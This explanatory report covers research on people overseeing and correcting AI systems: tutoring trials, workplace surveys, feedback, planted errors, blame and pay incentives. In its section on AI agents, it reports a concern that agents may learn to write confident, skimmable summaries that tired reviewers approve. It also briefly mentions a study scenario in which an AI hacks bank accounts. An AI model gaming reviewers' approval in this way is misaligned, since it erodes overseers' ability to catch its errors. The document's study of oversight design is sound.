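| All | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
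| Less experienced | 61% | 68% | 7 points |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% | 9 points |

When lower-rated tutors had the tool, their pupils did about as well as pupils of higher-rated tutors without it. The same pattern appeared in customer support, where novices gained most.

The figures measure the effect of having access to the tool, but tutors with access often didn't use it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. That calculation attributes the whole gain to the sessions in which tutors used it. But suppose a tutor learns from a suggestion on Monday to ask pupils how they got their answer, and does so on Tuesday without using the tool. Tuesday's gain is then an effect of mentorship, and the 14 points overstate the effect of each use.

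There is some evidence that tutors with access to the tool taught differently. The researchers trained software to classify more than 350,000 chat messages by teaching method. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often, while tutors without it gave about 10% more generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!" Some of the better questions may have been the tool's suggestions, sent unchanged. To find out what the tutors had learned, the researchers would have to take the tool away and see whether they kept asking such questions.

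Random assignment makes this a sound test of the tool. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the experts' reasoning, because no group of tutors had an ordinary language model without it. Pupils' participation and their ratings of the tutors did not improve detectably, and the trial was too short to measure the effect on end-of-year results. The researchers' rough estimate for a full year is very small, at 0.024 standard deviations, but the tool costs only about $20 per tutor.

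### Supervising an AI tutor

In the next trial, the AI system did the teaching and people corrected it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message to the pupil. One of 17 qualified teachers approved, edited or replaced the draft before the pupil saw anything.

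The tutors approved 76.4% of 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A later review of the drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful, so the tutors seldom had to correct the maths. They made 44.3% of their edits to change the pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood the problem and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone, for instance to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before.

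The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring. They also randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a tutor alone or a tutor supervising LearnLM.

| Result | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually answered a question on the topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
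| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any more help. Pupils did 5.5 points better with supervised LearnLM than with tutors alone, but plausible values range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better.

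The trial can't show what the tutors' edits achieved, because no pupils used LearnLM unsupervised. If unsupervised pupils would also have got 66% of the next questions right, the edits made no difference on this measure. If they would have got 60%, the edits raised the score by about six points, and if 70%, the edits lowered it by about four. The results in the table fit all three possibilities equally well. Comparing edited sessions with unedited ones wouldn't help, because tutors often stepped in when pupils were already frustrated.

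*StudentBench* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. But people did not supervise the AI in any group, and the students and material differed from those in the other study, so we can't subtract one study's result from the other's.

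Eedi could measure the effect of tutors' edits directly. In a random half of supervised sessions, the platform would send LearnLM's drafts unchanged unless the tutor marked one as wrong or harmful. In the other half, tutors would edit as usual. The difference in students' later answers between the two halves would be the effect of the edits to pace and tone, which made up most of what the tutors did.

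### When the mentor learns too

Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from supervising LearnLM. One said she used to try to identify a pupil's misconception herself, whereas LearnLM drafted questions asking pupils why they had chosen an answer. Another compared supervising LearnLM to watching a different teacher at work.

This is good for the tutors but bad for the comparison, because the same people also taught sessions alone, often on the same day. If they used LearnLM's questions in those sessions, they would have raised the "tutor alone" result and made LearnLM look less useful. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend giving each pupil the same kind of support for a whole study. It would also help to give each tutor only one kind of session. Testing the tutors without LearnLM before and after the study would show how much they had learned.

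### Fewer questions from junior colleagues

None of these studies measured one colleague teaching another, which is what people usually mean by mentorship. The most detailed recent evidence on that comes from Anthropic and consists mostly of opinions and hiring figures.

Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many now asked Claude first when they had a question they would once have taken to a colleague. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but added that the junior staff got better answers and "learn faster". About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team had not changed.

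The responses were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to answer. The number of questions is also a poor measure of mentorship. One employee said that Claude had cut their dependence on the team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer who answers five hard questions a month may be teaching more than one who answers fifty easy ones.

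Since early 2025, the share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical hires has also fallen, from 27% to 9%, and their share of technical staff from 21% to 14%. Token Runner quotes these figures from the October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues, which also found employees spending more time managing agents. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻.

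The number of juniors may have grown even though their share fell, because the company tripled in size. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, 21 juniors in a staff of 100 would have become 42 in a staff of 300. Each junior would then have about six colleagues senior to them, up from about four, and could in principle be getting more mentorship than before.

Managers explain their hiring in terms of the work rather than teaching. Hochstein notes that they now look for judgment and the ability to work independently, while agents take over the well-defined tasks that juniors used to do. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar reason in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*: the "returns on intuition" have grown. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.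 This prediction is plausible, but a few years of hiring data aren't enough to test it.

Anthropic sells the product that it credits with these changes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before a possible stock market listing. But the trend extends beyond one company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations was stable. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

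### Has anyone measured a loss of skill?

Fewer questions and fewer junior hires are changes in how people work and whom companies employ, but they don't measure skill. Some of the engineers in Anthropic's 2025 interviews feared that their skills were fading. They pointed out that someone who spends hours on a difficult bug learns how the whole system works, and that Claude often goes straight to the fault. Others thought they were learning more than before, but nobody tested either group.

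Anthropic tested skill in a separate experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. On a quiz about concepts they had used a few minutes earlier, those who used AI help scored 17% lower than those who coded by hand. Within the AI group, engineers who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to do better. They chose to work that way, so they may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

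The experiment shows that people can learn less from a task when AI helps with it, but not that anyone lost a skill they already had. It also doesn't test the senior engineer's claim that juniors learn faster from Claude than from colleagues, because the comparison group worked without AI or a mentor.

A company could test mentorship between colleagues in much the same way as the hospital. It would give its new juniors the same AI tools and randomly assign half of them to a weekly hour with a senior engineer. Six months later, all of them would review, without help, the same agent-written code containing planted faults. If individual scores typically vary by 15 percentage points, the company would need about 35 juniors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point benefit.

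It could then tell whether its mentoring works, but usually not which mentors are good at it. A senior engineer who teaches two juniors can be judged on only two scores, and the average of those scores would typically vary by about 11 points through luck and talent alone.

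## What feedback should people get about their corrections?

An organisation that has studied its people's corrections can tell them what it found. What it should tell them depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | What to show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Improve judgement | How a person's decisions of one kind turned out as a group | Once there are enough cases to compare |
| Keep attention on rare errors | Whether the person caught an error that someone had planted | At once |
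| Show that the work matters | What happened to the patient or customer, and what has changed because of the correction | When the outcome is known |

These purposes can conflict. If a hospital praises every correction to keep up its pharmacists' spirits, they won't learn which corrections were needed.

### Why people need to be told

People who work with an AI system may not notice when it gets worse. In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system, and the researchers lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

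The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The system also failed much more suddenly than most real systems do, and a slow decline would probably be harder to notice. A hospital can look for such a decline by counting errors across thousands of cases, more than any single physician sees.

Showing people every outcome may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. They were told that an AI system had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

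In the second of two experiments, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Whatever the patients' label, 70% recovered with or without it. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the physicians rated the drug at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second. At those rates, an average physician would have seen roughly these numbers:

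| AI label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Not treated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Less sensitive | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

Physicians saw about twice as many recoveries after treatment in the first group, but only because they had treated about twice as many people. A table like this would make the equal recovery rates easy to see, though Vinas and colleagues didn't test whether it would have changed the physicians' minds. The researchers also note that it may be reasonable to defer to an AI system about an unfamiliar disease, and that doctors usually have much more information than a label and an outcome.

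The mistake can harm patients when a drug does work. In the first experiment, the drug helped both groups of patients equally, but 105 physicians withheld it from 44% of those labelled less sensitive.

### Feedback that improves judgement

Feedback usually helps people perform better, but it often makes them perform worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results and found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, or about four points on a test where scores typically vary by 10 points. In more than a third of cases, feedback lowered performance, and chance could not explain this. The paper found no evidence that news of success and news of failure had different effects on average.

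The subject of the feedback seems to matter more. According to *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, feedback is likely to work best when the task is familiar and the feedback helps people learn, compares their work with a goal and doesn't draw attention to them personally. For example, "Check the date of the kidney test" is about the pharmacist's task, while "You are our most careful pharmacist" is about her.

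The best evidence from healthcare is Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 randomised trials that covers research up to June 2020. In these trials, someone measured health professionals' work against a standard and told them the result. Most participants were doctors, and the trials most often concerned prescribing or ordering tests.

In the 177 trials that allowed a direct comparison between feedback and no feedback, the share of cases handled as recommended was an average of 6.2 percentage points higher with feedback. Staff who had followed a guideline in 60 of 100 cases would follow it in about 66. This average gives more weight to larger trials. The median gain was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no gain or a decline.

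Feedback tended to help more when:

- it covered the person's own work, not just their team's
- it compared that work with top performers or a fixed target
- a colleague whom the person already knew was involved in giving it
- it included conversation as well as written results
- it came with a specific plan for improvement
- the person had plenty of room to improve

Comparing people with the average of all their colleagues had no detectable benefit. Trials that gave feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than those that gave it once, which the reviewers had not expected. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, which may have differed in other ways. Direct comparisons within trials support showing people how their peers did, rather than giving no comparison, and helping them pick out the most important cases.

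These trials had an agreed standard for good work. For corrections, an organisation first has to find one. Demand planners have the actual sales, so their company can score each change to a forecast. In this invented example, a planner made 125 changes in one quarter:

| Type of change | Number | Brought the forecast closer to sales | Average forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised for a promotion | 40 | 16 | −12 units |
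| Lowered | 25 | 18 | +20 units |
| Small changes | 60 | 31 | 0 units |

The average over all 125 changes is close to zero, so a single score would suggest that the planner's work makes no difference. The breakdown is more useful because it suggests that the planner should make smaller increases for promotions and stop making small changes. The company should wait for a quarter's results before drawing this conclusion, because a single forecast can miss through bad luck.

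A pharmacist has no such objective score, but the hospital can have experts who don't know the outcomes rate a sample of her decisions. She could learn, for example, that they agreed with 18 of her 20 corrections for kidney function but only 9 of her 20 for drug interactions. The sample should include doses she approved, or she won't learn about the errors she missed.

### How airports plant threats in luggage

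Good judgement doesn't help if people stop looking carefully. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Like airport security staff, who rarely see a real bomb, people who check a good AI system rarely see a serious error.

Many airports use threat image projection to deal with this problem:

1. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags.
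2. The security officer, called a screener, presses a button if the image looks suspicious.
3. The system immediately reports whether it had planted a threat. If so, the screener checks the bag's image again without it. If not, staff search the bag.
4. If the screener misses a planted threat, the system reports that too.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' results on planted images measure real skill. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more planted threats were more likely to catch real banned items that testers tried to smuggle through in almost 1,200 covert tests. An earlier study had found this link in one dataset but not in another.

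A screener's score needs many planted images to be reliable. With about 100 images, reliability reached 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This was true only when the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them on average. With k times as many images, reliability rises from r to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

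Buser and colleagues say that a score with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 takes almost 390 images under the formula.

Useful results can go unanalysed, even at airports. The US Congress's audit office recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete results from its airports and analyse them nationally (GAO, 2016).

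### Do planted threats help people find real ones?

Measuring attention well doesn't necessarily improve it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 81 students searched a screen for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary searches. The researchers mixed in 50 more searches that always contained a letter, one letter in 40 of them and the other in 10.

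| Letter | Found without planted searches | Found with planted searches |
|---|---|---|
| Planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |

These figures cover only the ordinary searches. The second gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In an earlier experiment, when every planted search contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain this result. The students didn't raise more false alarms.

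Planting helped even when students got no feedback, so much of the benefit probably came from making the letter seem less rare. Feedback seemed to matter most for the letter planted less often. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, partly because students who miss a planted letter otherwise never learn it was there.

Planted errors therefore have to resemble real ones. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 planted images from their airport. About a third looked unrealistic, either because of a technical flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would have put the item there. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

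Screeners who learn to spot such flaws might do well on planted threats and miss real ones. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that 83 screeners detected planted items more easily when they lay at an odd angle to everything else. But the effect on the airport's overall results was small. The researchers estimated that without such images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

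### Planting errors in an AI system's proposals

A hospital could do the same with drug doses. Past errors by its own dosing program would make the most realistic test cases. If the hospital planted only errors involving kidney function, the pharmacist might get better at catching those but not at catching a dose meant for another patient. The hospital also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of yet.

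The software would have to withdraw each planted dose as soon as the pharmacist approved or corrected it, then show her the real proposal. Otherwise a planted dose she failed to catch could poison someone. The log would also need to mark planted cases, so that nobody later counts them as the program's errors or as harm the pharmacist prevented.

Planted errors can help show whether a correction rate fell because the program improved or because the reviewer missed more errors, which the correction log alone can't show. In the earlier example, the pharmacist's correction rate fell from 5% to 3.75% in a year, perhaps because the program had improved. That explanation is plausible if she caught 80% of planted errors in both years. If the share she caught fell from 80% to 60%, she may also have been missing more real errors. Catching three-quarters as many real errors would by itself lower her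 correction rate from 5% to 3.75%.

If a hospital planted an error in one of every 40 doses, a pharmacist who checks 4,000 doses a year would see 100 planted errors a year. The hospital would need almost four years of her results to give her a score with a reliability of 0.9, if pharmacists differ from one another about as much as screeners do. But she can learn from each error she misses as soon as she hears about it.

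### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also recommend planting errors. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skill needed to do it well. They add that a tired person approves plans quickly. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success in training, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which people would then check even less carefully.

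Their proposals include:

- having people record their own decision before they see the agent's
- planting errors, and responding to misses with a break, a change of task or more training
- checking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, or stop asking for evidence when more is at stake
- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI
- rewarding careful checking instead of the amount of work approved

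Mitchell and colleagues drew on research into automation and human attention for this position paper, but some of the ideas are new, and they did not test the proposals on people overseeing agents.

There is already some evidence against the first proposal. In the heart-sound experiment, one group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI system's answer. According to Neely, this didn't improve their performance. In the final stage, when the system was always wrong, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The experiment had only 48 physicians, so part of the gap may be due to chance, but hospitals shouldn't assume that this remedy works.

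Review times are also ambiguous, because a person may work faster when they are tired, more skilled or given easier cases. Planted errors help distinguish these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff.

### Showing people that their work matters

The best-known experiments on this subject are by the psychologist Adam Grant. In a 2007 study, Grant and colleagues had some callers at a university fundraising centre talk briefly with a student whose scholarship the donations had paid for. A month later, these callers were spending more than twice as long on the phone and raising more than twice as much money as before. Callers who only read a letter from the student, or had no contact with him, did not improve. In a 2008 experiment by Grant, lifeguards who read about rescues by other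 lifeguards worked more hours afterwards.

The lifeguards are a closer match for the pharmacist than the fundraisers are, because both do work that seldom leads to a visible rescue. Fundraisers who make more calls usually raise more money, but extra corrections may simply mean that the pharmacist is changing more safe doses. The experiments are evidence that seeing who benefits can increase effort, not that it improves judgement. Both experiments come from the same researcher, so neither is an independent replication of the other.

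Nobody knows which patients the pharmacist saved, so she can't meet them the way a fundraiser can meet a student who received a scholarship. The hospital can tell her about the randomised trials in which pharmacists' services reduced harm from medicines. It can also tell her when one of her corrections has led to a better program, which she can see for herself.

Planted errors may also help with motivation. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said planted threats made their work more engaging.

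### A message after a corrected dose

In the enoxaparin case, the pharmacist halved a patient's daily dose because the program had used an old kidney result. A hospital that wanted to encourage her might send this:

> Well done! Your quick thinking saved a patient from a dangerous bleed and saved the hospital €434. You have now prevented harm 100 times this year. You're one of our best pharmacists!

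Nobody knows whether the patient would have bled. The €434 saving is an estimate, and the figure of 100 counts every correction as a prevented harm. The last sentence is praise with no information about the dose, and research on feedback gives reason to avoid that. If the pharmacist believes the message, she may start correcting doses more readily, including safe ones.

A more accurate message could look like this:

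> You changed this patient's enoxaparin from 80 mg every 12 hours to 80 mg every 24 hours. By day 7, he had had no bleeding and no new clot. The program had used a kidney result from three months earlier, and the new result arrived eight minutes after the program made its proposal. At the level of kidney function in the new result, doctors usually give this dose once a day. We can't tell whether he would have bled on the original dose. Five reviewers who didn't know the outcome estimated the chance of harm at between 10% and 60%. A doctor or nurse might also have noticed the problem. Because of your correction, the program now recalculates doses whenever a new kidney result comes in.

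The hospital should include the last paragraph only if it has changed the program. The message gives the reviewers' range because a single figure wouldn't show how much they disagreed. Five people can't rate every corrected dose, so the hospital would send messages like this for a sample of cases and for any that led to a change.

It could test the messages by sending them to a randomly chosen half of its pharmacists. If the messages help, that half should catch more planted errors than the other half without changing more correct doses.

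### When the correction was wrong or its effect is unknown

If a correction puts a patient at risk, the hospital should tell the pharmacist and the doctor immediately so that they can fix it. Other messages can wait until reviewers have judged the decision without knowing how it turned out. Here are four invented cases:

| What happened | What the hospital could tell her |
|---|---|
| She read another patient's kidney result and halved a correct dose | "The result of 24 ml/min belonged to another patient. This patient's was 65, so the original dose was right. The doctor restored it the same day. Please check the admission number before changing a dose." |
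| She was right to lower a dose, but the patient developed a clot | "The patient developed a clot on day 5. Reviewers who didn't know this agreed with the lower dose. We can't tell whether the higher dose would have prevented the clot." |
| The patient moved to another hospital on day 2 | "Reviewers agreed with your change. We don't know what happened to the patient after day 2." |
| She approved a dose that was too high, and the patient bled | "The new kidney result was in the chart when you approved this dose. It called for one injection a day instead of two. The higher dose raised the risk of bleeding, but we can't be sure that it caused this bleed." |

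In the second case, a message that mentioned only the clot might teach her to stop lowering doses even when a patient's kidneys are failing. In the third, a message saying "no harm reported" would be true, but she would probably take it to mean that the patient was fine.

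## What goes wrong when people are judged by their corrections?

A hospital that tells a pharmacist how her corrections turned out also builds a file on her. Her manager may later use it to set her pay, or to decide whether she was at fault when a patient came to harm. Those decisions depend partly on how people assign responsibility to someone who works with an AI system. Knowing about the file may also change how she works.

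### Who people hold responsible

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake with loans. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided 100 points of responsibility between the two. The table shows how many points the same human member received when the partner was a person and when it was an AI system.

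| Mistake | Who the person was | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified customer finances | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans too large to repay | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination, last experiment | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discrimination, last experiment | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

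(For the falsified finances, the paper gives both 64.6 and 65.6, but its statistical results fit 64.6.)

Participants gave the person 7 to 13 more points when the partner was an AI system, even when they imagined themselves in the role. They saw the person as freer to make decisions than the AI system, and this accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points in the second experiment.

All the cases were imaginary and came from one line of work, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. The participants' reasoning may also be fair in many workplaces, since a person can usually overrule the AI system, but it would be unfair to someone who had to approve 200 proposals an hour or had no authority to reject them.

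People sometimes blame the AI system more than the human, as 50 participants did in one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In that experiment's story, a user told an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Unlike the bank stories, this one made clear who had chosen the harmful method.

An AI system can't pay damages or lose a licence, so its share of the blame may end up with someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told these participants that the system could not legally be at fault and asked them to redivide the fault among the victim, the company that provided the system and the person who used it. Some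 of the AI system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the counting method. An incident form that has a box for the employee's error but none for the software's could have a similar effect.

### Less credit, but no less blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that when an AI system supplies most of the effort and skill, its user has a weaker claim to credit for a good result but is still to blame for careless use. This is because people have to contribute effort, talent or some sacrifice to deserve credit, while carelessness can be enough to deserve blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that people whose job is to supervise AI may face "achievement gaps", in which the work produces good results that nobody can claim as an achievement.

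This is an argument about what people deserve. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public judges this way, in an experiment with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post without AI, with a standard language model or with a model trained further on Robin's own writing, then skimmed the post and published it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated Robin's credit if the post helped many people, or Robin's blame if it spread harmful disinformation. The table shows how the ratings for each model differed from those for writing without AI.

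| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personal model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Only the three drops in credit for the standard model and the two British increases in blame were statistically significant. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled its comparison group. The results fit the argument fairly well. The personal model largely restored Robin's credit, perhaps because participants counted the effort of writing the posts that trained it.

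Robin only skimmed the post, though, and the experiment never tested a case where Robin found and fixed a serious error. A pharmacist who notices that a program has used an old kidney result shows skill, so on Porsdam Mann and colleagues' reasoning she deserves credit. She can get it only if someone knows what she did, which is a good reason to keep individual records.

### Blaming the wrong decision

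People can also misjudge which of their own decisions caused a failure, especially when they learn the result only at the end. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to use over seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to attack the enemy's with. Neither adviser always gave the best advice.

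Players usually scored best when they sent their defending aircraft late and a few at a time, and the timing of the attack mattered less. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept the same approach to defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their plan.

The conclusion is tentative because the "best" defence was the one that had worked best in these games, and the researchers did not analyse the players' own explanations. But a manager who reviews a failed project months later has a similar problem. If an engineer overrode an agent six times, the manager may blame the most noticeable override rather than the one that caused the failure.

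### Paying people to check

Organisations have a sound reason to reward checking, because otherwise a sensible person may do too little of it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. A person who wants to earn as much as possible for their effort will accept an AI system's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that the AI and the person would be right, γ is the reward for a right answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the effort of working out the answer, in the same units. Suppose a right answer earns 6 points, a wrong one loses 4, and the effort is equivalent to losing 1 point. Then λ / (γ + β) is 0.1, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept answers from a system that is right only 70% of the time. In the model, a bonus of λ / P(human), here 1.25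 points, for each answer the person works out correctly removes the incentive to accept answers from a less accurate system.

Holstein and colleagues tried such bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw an AI system's answer and chose to accept it or identify the picture themselves.

| Pay | Accepted the AI answer | Correct overall | Correct where people tend to beat the AI |
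|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for any picture solved correctly | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving one correctly when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus made people look much more independent and slightly less accurate. Many chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the AI system's answer. This happened at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of the increase must be honest agreement, because people who solve more pictures will more often reach the same answer as the AI system. But some participants wrote that they had done it for the money.

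The targeted bonus did better, particularly on pictures where human judgement was most useful. It also increased mental effort, and people finished fewer pictures. To use it, an employer needs to know fairly accurately when the AI system is likely to be wrong.

### Why a bonus crowds out unrecorded help

Most jobs also include useful work that never enters a log. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides her attention among several tasks. In a simple version with two tasks, the employer can measure the results of one but not the other:

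pay = fixed wage + b × measured output

The employee cares only about how much she works in total, not which task she does, and she will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. If b is zero, she loses nothing by dividing her time as her employer asks. If b is above zero, every hour she moves to the measured task raises her pay at no extra effort, so she spends all her time on it. An employer who needs both tasks should then pay no bonus. The model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output and their staff respond strongly to bonuses.

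Suppose a hospital pays its pharmacist €5 for each recorded correction. The figures are invented:

| How she spends an hour | Recorded corrections | Bonus | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking doses carefully | 2 | €10 | 2 |
| Making pointless changes to safe doses | 20 | €100 | 0 |
| Teaching a colleague to check kidney results | 0 | €0 | 5 over the next few months |
| Getting a faulty rule in the program fixed | 0 | €0 | 50 over the next year |

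If a pharmacist were paid a bonus for each correction, she would earn nothing for her most useful hour, the one she spends teaching the program. Teaching would also reduce her future bonuses, because a better program needs fewer corrections. The bonus would give her a reason to change a dose whenever she was unsure, though most pharmacists care about their patients and wouldn't spend all day changing safe doses.

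Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests giving measurable tasks to some employees and the rest to others. A hospital could, for example, make one pharmacist responsible for teaching. That would protect teaching, but a count of corrections would still include pointless ones.

### Thirteen good overrides out of 20

The hospital might instead have experts judge each override and pay for the share that were good. If a pharmacist made 20 overrides and the experts approved of 13, her score is 65%. With so few cases, luck has a large effect. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

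[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

| Good overrides | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 65 of 100 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| 325 of 500 | 65% | 61% to 69% |

A pharmacist with 13 good overrides out of 20 may usually be right or may do no better than a coin toss, since 20 tosses of a fair coin produce 13 or more heads about 13% of the time.

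The problem gets worse when a manager ranks people. Suppose 50 equally skilled pharmacists each have a 65% chance of being right on any override. After 20 overrides each, about six of them will score 80% or more, and another six 50% or less. The hospital might promote people from the top group and send the bottom group for training, although they differ only in luck. The hospital would need about 330 overrides from each pharmacist to have a good chance of distinguishing one who is right 65% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time.

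The interval accounts only for chance. It leaves out disagreement among the experts, which was considerable among the German pharmacists who scored the same cases. It also leaves out differences in how difficult each person's cases are. If the program stops making obvious mistakes, only the difficult decisions remain, and a pharmacist's score may fall even though her judgement is no worse.

### What a falling count can mean

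Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Like the drop in the pharmacist's correction rate, this could be good or bad news. The table uses invented error rates and assumes that every intervention corrects one error:

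| | Errors per session | Share caught | Interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6.75 | 80% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| December, if the agent improved | 4.1 | 80% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| December, if staff became less careful | 6.75 | 49% | 3.3 | 3.4 |

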